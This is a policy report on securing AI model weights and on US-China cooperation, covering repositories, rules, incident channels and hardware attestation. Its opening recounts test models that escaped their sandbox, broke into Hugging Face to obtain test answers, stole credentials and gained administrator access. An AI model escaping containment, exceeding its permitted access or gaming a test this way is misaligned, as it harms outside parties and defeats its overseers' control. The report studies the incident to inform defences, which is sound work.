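Professional hosts are vulnerable too. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) explains that it was measuring how well the models could exploit software flaws and had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The models had no direct internet access, but they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in supporting software. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

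OpenAI's later technical report states that, during the intrusion, the models ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that they spent about two and a half days inside the network.

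Neither company reports that the models stole or altered any published weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, states that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and confirmed that its software packages were clean. According to a later, fuller timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the models accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. OpenAI adds that the models changed one private code repository, but the change never reached released software.

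These findings are reassuring, but the public has to trust Hugging Face's account of them. Signatures would let users check for themselves whether a model has been replaced. An intruder who controls the platform can replace a model and its listed hash, but can't forge the developer's signature as long as the developer keeps its private key elsewhere. A developer that keeps unreleased weights in a private repository should include that repository when it rates its own security.

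OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the break-in. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to a test in which models were passing messages to each other and probing the network, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI found that models had taken administrator-level control of the supporting software. It blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the hacking tests two days later. OpenAI did not find the break-in until an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced it.

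Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened access to its servers. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a staff member within minutes on any day.

OpenAI locked away the weights of the research prototype and stopped using it. High-risk tests must now run in isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning. If staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a serious alert, they are expected to pause the work. The company believes its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the June alert shows that an earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

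### What repositories and cloud companies can do

Repositories also have to decide what to do about models with deliberately removed safeguards. In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had tags advertising this. That count doesn't show how many people use the models, and it misses altered models uploaded without such a tag.

A repository can label models that lack safeguards, hide them from its search results, ask users to identify themselves before downloading, or delete them. A cloud company can decline to sell access to them, and SentinelLABS notes that it can also shut down a customer's machine, revoke its credentials or restrict its network traffic. Hugging Face seems to treat malware more strictly than missing safeguards. It removed the fake OpenAI repository that carried malware, though only after 244,000 downloads, while thousands of models openly advertised that they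 had no safeguards.

Better labels would be a modest first step. They now depend on the uploader's honesty, but a repository has the weights and can examine them itself. It could find a model's parent with a fingerprinting method such as SELF, which recognised an altered copy of a Qwen model. It could then give both models the same harmful requests and label the new one if it refused far fewer. Comparing the two would avoid wrongly labelling a model whose parent never refused such requests.

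Deleting altered models could inconvenience some legitimate users, including security researchers. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. This is a good argument for letting defenders run capable models themselves, but a weaker one for hosting altered models, since the company reports using the ordinary GLM-5.2.

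The main objection to deletion is that the copies will move elsewhere, and the survey of Ollama servers supports this. The servers were spread over more than 4,000 networks, and many ran in homes or on cheap rented machines, where no large company can intervene. SentinelLABS could not identify the type of network for 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method. Someone determined to find an altered model will probably succeed, whatever Hugging Face does.

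Deletion could still reduce casual use, because people who have to search obscure sites may give up or download malware instead. Restrictions on commercial hosting could have a larger effect on the most capable models. Models on the exposed servers most commonly had 8 to 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single good computer. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits, nearly all the memory of a server with eight B200 GPUs. Few people own such a machine, so most who wanted to run an altered Kimi K3 would have to rent one or pay a company that already runs the model.

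Cloud companies can easily control which models they offer as a service, but they may not know what a customer runs on a rented machine. Confidential computing would also hide an altered model from them. A cloud company could require attestation from customers who rent enough GPUs to run the largest models, but it would need a way to recognise altered weights without reading them.

The survey also suggests that developers' precautions before release matter more than hosts' actions afterwards. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families on the exposed servers, whichever way SentinelLABS counted. If the developers of a few popular families filtered dangerous material out of their training data, every copy would keep that protection, including those on home servers that no cloud company can switch off.

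## How governments could cooperate on these defences

A government can regulate the developers and hosts on its own territory, but it has no authority over most of the places where a leaked or altered copy of a model can run. A leaked copy of miqu, a model from the French company Mistral, appeared on the American platform Hugging Face. SentinelLABS found exposed model servers in 130 countries.

Each country also depends on the security of other countries' developers. Suppose five countries each have a developer with an equally dangerous closed model, and each model has a 5% chance of leaking in a given year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A country that cut its own developer's risk to 1% would lower that chance only to about 19%. If all five did so, it would fall to about 5%.

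### What binds developers now

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that the Act presumes a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories state which attackers, including insiders, they intend to stop, and they protect the weights until they delete or publish them.

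The code exempts a model from these security commitments if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. The best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models in general ability, so a closed model could lose its protection within months of release. The exemption makes sense when the open model is better at everything, but it is riskier when the closed model is still ahead in one dangerous field, such as hacking, where the gap is longer.

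American federal measures have mostly been short-lived or voluntary. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for evaluating high-risk models before release, according to Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper in The Wire China (2026). California goes further with a frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, that requires the largest developers to publish and follow their own plans for securing unreleased weights, though it does not set a minimum level of security.

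China's AI rules have focused heavily on controlling content. Loke and Casper report that in 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly. A developer could therefore satisfy regulators in the EU, California and China and still not know whether it meets any common standard.

### A test for cooperation between rivals

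Allies can share most security knowledge at little risk, but the United States and China, which make most of the leading models, are rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes four risks a government could consider when deciding what to work on with a rival. The work could advance dangerous AI abilities in general, help the rival's AI more than the government's own, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in a shared tool.

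They applied these questions to four areas of research.

| Area | Main worries | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Inspectors learn about a rival's hardware; a rival hides a flaw that lets it cheat | Less challenging |
| Shared protocols and standards | Countries steer the rules to favour their own companies | Less challenging |
| Shared computers and software | The rival uses them for harmful projects or tampers with them | More challenging |
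| Evaluations of models | Techniques that bring out a model's full ability also help to improve it | More challenging |

Bucknall and colleagues do not advise governments to avoid the two harder areas. Their ratings are expert judgements, and they did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. They all worked at European or North American institutions, so their ratings are a better guide to what Western governments might fear than to what the Chinese government might fear.

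Chinese researchers have endorsed a similar idea. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI and Anthropic, contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It describes research on managing AI's risks as "often an area of mutual interest", at least where sensitive intellectual property is not involved. It also calls managing the misuse of open-weight models "a shared international interest", because the risks spread across borders and nobody can reverse a release. Its priorities include tests for worst-case misuse, tools to trace harmful models to their source, and shared filters to keep weapons-related material out of training data.

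The contributors spoke for themselves, so the document does not commit their employers or governments. It also only weakly confirms the earlier paper, because it cites that paper to support the point about mutual interest, and Yoshua Bengio, Sören Mindermann, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and Fazl Barez worked on both.

### Warnings about threats

Warnings are the simplest thing to share. If one developer detects an attack and describes it, others can look for the same signs in their own systems. Governments can add what their intelligence agencies know and pass the warning on without naming the victim.

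In an example from within one country, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, released a joint advisory on distillation on 8 September 2026. They accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu) of extracting abilities from American models on a large scale. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a summary for water utilities, reports that the agencies matched the companies' tactics to a public catalogue of attacks on AI and described several that the catalogue lacked. The agencies also recommended that AI providers share information with one another.

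A common catalogue makes warnings more useful because it lets two companies tell whether they are seeing the same thing. Governments could use the same approach for weight theft. The advisory itself would do little to stop a leak, since distillation does not involve copying weights. It is also public, so the six companies can read it and change their methods.

According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The article objects that an innocent customer would get worse answers and have no way to know. Combining this practice with shared lists of suspects would be dangerous, because one company's mistake could lead all the others to give that customer worse answers too.

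The advisory said that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls short of accusing Beijing of directing them. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the allegations as an attack on the country's AI development. The White House had made a similar accusation in April, in a memo from its science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories. The September allegations that Zhipu was still extracting data in mid-year are consistent with that doubt.

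### Warnings about incidents

A country may also need to warn a rival about its own accidents. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI discovered the break-in three days after Hugging Face announced it. Both companies are American. If the models had broken into a Chinese platform, its owner would have had no obvious way to find out whether an American laboratory was responsible, and the Chinese government might have mistaken the accident for a deliberate attack.

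The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for such cases, after several months of preparation. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that during Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two presidents agreed to hold government talks on AI. Chen (2026) called them the first official talks between the two countries devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office, in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. On 20 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

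Both governments announced the channel after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their almost identical statements. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, and planned another exchange for November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups for keeping disputes from escalating.

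On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, a week later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

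The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews reported the meeting under the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an agreement to keep humans involved in major military actions but mentions no decision about the incident channel. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

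Little of the promised channel exists yet. Officials still have to agree on what counts as an incident. Leaked weights are a difficult case because a government is unlikely to tell a rival that one of its laboratories has lost a model. Doing so would reveal a weakness and encourage the rival to look for a copy. The government has more reason to report the leak once the model is circulating publicly, because the leak is no longer secret and other countries have to prepare for misuse.

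*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper by the American think tank IAPS, proposes that the United States and China agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. IAPS argues that past dialogues lasted when they met regularly, had a narrow scope and offered both sides something useful. Routine exchanges would be especially valuable because officials who already know each other can interpret an alarming message more easily.

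Staffing this cooperation may be as hard as agreeing on definitions. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the United States sent technical experts to talks in Geneva in May 2024, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote for the university's centre for international security (CISS) that China had not yet publicly set out a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion.

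### Common security standards

Governments could also agree on how well developers should protect their weights and how assessors would check this. A shared standard would let developers show foreign customers or regulators that they meet a known level of security. It would also make it harder for a developer to gain an advantage by spending less on protection.

Bucknall and colleagues think rival countries could work together on methods for protecting weights, specifications for secure hardware, and ways for outsiders to verify security without seeing the weights. They point to nuclear inspections and international standards for cryptographic equipment. Countries share the cryptographic standards but build their own devices and choose their own keys.

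This approach mostly passes their test. Writing down methods that both sides already know does not make AI more capable, and neither side needs access to the other's models. The main danger is that detailed discussion could expose weaknesses in existing systems. Countries could also try to write rules that favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese firms have benefited from some telecommunications standards in this way, but that such misuse is the exception.

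Allies and industry publish some guidance. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* describes a joint information sheet on risks from training data, models, software, hardware and outside services. Anyone can read such guidance, so governments already share much of their basic advice with rivals.

A common audit is further off. RAND's security levels are the obvious starting point, but no country has an agreed method for checking whether a company meets them. A developer might also refuse to show its defences to an international auditor who could report to a foreign intelligence service. Developers would more readily accept inspectors from a neutral country, or inspectors from their own country who use a common method.

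Chinese companies may also see less reason to join. Several publish the weights of their best models, so preventing theft matters less to them than to OpenAI or Anthropic. They might care more about protecting unreleased models and training methods.

### Joint tests of open-weight models

Two governments can test an open-weight model together without asking its developer for special access. Each can download the files, check by hash that they match the other's copy, and run the same tampering test. By comparing results, the governments would have the same evidence about how easily someone can remove the model's safeguards and what the model can do afterwards. The developer could also show customers abroad that its model had passed a test that the developer's home government did not control.

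Loke and Casper consider cooperation on open-weight models unusually promising because researchers anywhere can inspect published weights, so neither side has to trust the other. The US and China already do much of this work in parallel. They report that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested open models, including DeepSeek's, for unsafe behaviour. In China, a think tank linked to the government evaluated 15 leading open coding models. Researchers have also built some common tests, such as TamperBench, which covers American, Chinese and French models.

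Friendly governments have gone further. Bucknall and colleagues mention that the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model, and that an international network of such institutes ran a pilot exercise using software from Britain and Singapore.

Even so, evaluations are one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues rate as more challenging. A serious tampering test is designed to bring out the most dangerous behaviour possible, so its training data and techniques are hazardous. A test that measures progress towards a weapon could also help someone build one. Governments could reduce the risk by sharing software and scores but not the most sensitive questions, or by comparing methods on a harmless stand-in subject, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine.

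Testing published weights also comes too late to stop their release. Joint testing would be more useful before publication, but the developer would then have to give unreleased weights to a foreign government, and the testing would lose the advantage of requiring little trust. As a compromise, each country could test its own developers' models before release using an agreed method, and other countries could repeat the test on the published files. The repeat tests could embarrass a government that had approved a model with weak safeguards.

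Politics could undermine the test results. The American tests of DeepSeek used American models for comparison, so they were easy to read as a contest between countries. Loke and Casper warn that the American and Chinese governments may be tempted to use safety standards against each other. After the September advisory, Chinese companies may doubt that an American tester would treat them fairly.

### Tracing where a model came from

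When a dangerous model appears online, investigators in several countries may need to know which developer trained it and whether someone has altered it. Governments could share methods for finding this out and keep a register of short model fingerprints, such as those SELF produces, so that developers would not have to hand over their weights.

Bucknall and colleagues did not assess fingerprinting separately, but it resembles the verification methods they rate as less challenging. Comparing two models does not make either more capable. But a fingerprint computed from weights might reveal something about a closed model's design, so the developer would want to know how much it reveals before depositing the fingerprint abroad.

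Governments should share tests that compare weights. But the secret questions used in planted fingerprints stop working once a rival knows them, so governments should leave those with the developer until it needs to prove a claim.

Several research groups have published tracing methods, but they disagree on what counts as a match. To avoid more disputes like the one over Huawei's Pangu, an international standard could require that a tracing method first be tested on unrelated models, that its false-positive rate be stated, and that the accused company have a chance to respond. The standard would also need to distinguish copying weights from distillation, which is training on another model's answers. Comparing weights could show that a Chinese laboratory had not copied an American model's weights, but not whether it had distilled the model.

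### Hardware that lets one state check another

If governments ever agree to limit how they train or run dangerous models, each will want evidence that the others are complying. Attestation, which cloud customers use to check what software a remote machine is running, could provide some of that evidence without revealing the models.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, favours a proposed design called FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees). It would put an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors the chip's use. The system could combine reports from many chips into a single statement, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed computing limit. Several governments might have to approve any change to the rules.

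Gomes suggests starting with three rules. Chips would record any training run above a certain size. The most capable models would run only on machines whose identity had been verified, which would make stolen copies harder to use. Chips would also check in periodically and lose some capability if they did not. An international body would oversee the system, in a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

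Bucknall and colleagues put verification among the easier areas for cooperation. They warn, however, that inspectors might learn about a data centre's equipment or security, and that a country that helped design the system might hide a flaw in it. They suggest developing the technology openly, with rewards for finding faults. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with sensors of limited resolution. A well-designed chip would similarly reveal only the information the agreement requires.

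The basic technology exists, but rival governments would not trust it in its current form. Today's attestation depends on keys that NVIDIA, Intel and AMD control. Chinese officials have little reason to believe a certificate from an American manufacturer, and American officials would be equally wary of one from Huawei. The two countries are also increasingly using different hardware. Bessent told CNBC that the H200 was the most advanced NVIDIA chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few while they tried to build their own. A system built into NVIDIA's chips alone would miss a growing share of Chinese computing.

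Older chips would also stay in use. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the feature, older chips would still supply half of it after one year and an eighth after three. That may be acceptable for limiting huge training runs, which need thousands of recent chips.

It is much less useful against the removal of safeguards. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, with 6.9 billion parameters and 305 million tokens, needed about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ calculations. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is about 800,000 times higher. Gomes criticises European rules because the most dangerous modifications need too little computing to trigger them, yet his first rule also applies only above a threshold. He mentions limits on machines that do not take part, but a limit low enough to prevent a $50 fine-tuning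 run would also prevent much ordinary research.

### Does sharing security knowledge help the rival?

Governments have reasonable grounds to be suspicious of security cooperation. A rival that learns how a developer detects theft can look for ways to avoid detection. Joint work can also reveal which defences a country lacks. Better security makes the rival's own laboratories harder to spy on, so a government that relies on intelligence about foreign AI could lose by helping to protect it.

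After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent similarly argued that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Someone who takes this view will see little value in making a competitor's models safer if doing so slows American ones.

A model that leaks from a rival country can hurt everyone. Bucknall and colleagues cite a precedent for helping a rival with security. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. American officials wanted Soviet weapons to be secure against accidents and rogue officers. The early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away anything important about American bombs.

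The analogy works best for protection against outsiders. A criminal group that steals a model from China or the United States could use it to attack hospitals in the other country. Both governments therefore gain from measures at RAND's first three levels. RAND has already published these measures, so discussing them with a rival reveals little.

The two highest levels are meant to stop states, and the likely attackers include the countries that would be sharing the knowledge, so governments have good reason to keep details at these levels secret. The exact size of an upload limit, the threshold that triggers an alarm and the location of decoy weights are useful to an attacker and unnecessary for a common standard. Bucknall and colleagues similarly propose that countries share high-level protocols while each developer's specific measures stay confidential.

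Some cases will fall between these categories. If American researchers find a flaw in confidential computing that affects chips worldwide, telling Chinese operators would help them protect their models but could also alert Chinese intelligence services to a weakness they can exploit. Security researchers often tell the manufacturer about a flaw first and publish it after the manufacturer has released a fix. This practice would suit an agreement on AI security better than a promise to share every flaw immediately.

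### Restricting open release or governing it jointly

The hardest disagreement is over whether companies should publish the weights of very capable models at all. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at GovAI, argues that some models likely to appear soon could pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of publishing them, and that developers should not release those models openly, at least at first. Developers could instead give researchers and other users more limited kinds of access.

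Later evidence has strengthened part of this argument. No published safeguard reliably survives a capable attacker who has the weights, and nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. Restricting the release of weights avoids both problems, provided that nobody else publishes a comparable model.

One critic, Gomes, argues that restrictions by one country cannot contain models that others can copy and publish, and that they push users towards hidden or foreign services. He is also concerned about fairness. A study he cites found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 have regions that offer GPUs. For much of the world, downloading a model that someone else has trained is the only practical way to run one independently.

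His evidence that restrictions displace risk is mostly indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips out of American control, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade rules on things that already exist, but outsiders have no copy of an unreleased model to smuggle unless someone steals one. Restrictions are therefore likely to fail against today's open-weight models, but could work for a much more capable model that only a few companies can build.

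Gomes also points out that fine-tuning can weaken closed models when developers sell it as a service. But these developers keep the screening and monitoring that they would give up by releasing the weights.

Loke and Casper would start with cooperation on open-weight models. They argue that both governments want a thriving open-model industry, and that a serious incident could turn the public in both countries against it. They also doubt that national barriers would hold. China blocks Hugging Face, yet Chinese companies produce 41% of the models people download from it. As a modest first step, they propose a working group of technical and policy experts that would meet regularly to exchange concerns and good practice. The group could later develop common standards for high-risk open-weight models and perhaps agree on limits that no model should cross.

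Brookings also lists the approach to open-source models among the issues the two governments need to address for their talks to start well. Leaving it out might make the talks easier, since both governments see commercial and strategic value in leading the field, but it would postpone the question on which each country most depends on the other's decision.

Restriction and joint governance overlap. A joint standard that limited dangerous abilities would restrict some releases, and a restriction would last longer if both countries applied it. Supporters of the two approaches disagree mainly about whether to wait for a joint agreement before restricting releases. Those who favour early restriction fear that a dangerous model will be public before diplomats finish their work, while those who favour joint governance fear that a country acting alone will lose influence over open models without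 making them safer.

The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so a ban on them by the United States alone would leave users with Chinese models and prevent little. A government can still ask its own developers to test each model under tampering before release and to hold back those that give serious new help to attackers. This would not need a treaty and would give the working group results to compare. The American government would have to accept that Chinese developers might still publish a similar model, perhaps within a few months, and use that time to repair the systems it could attack.
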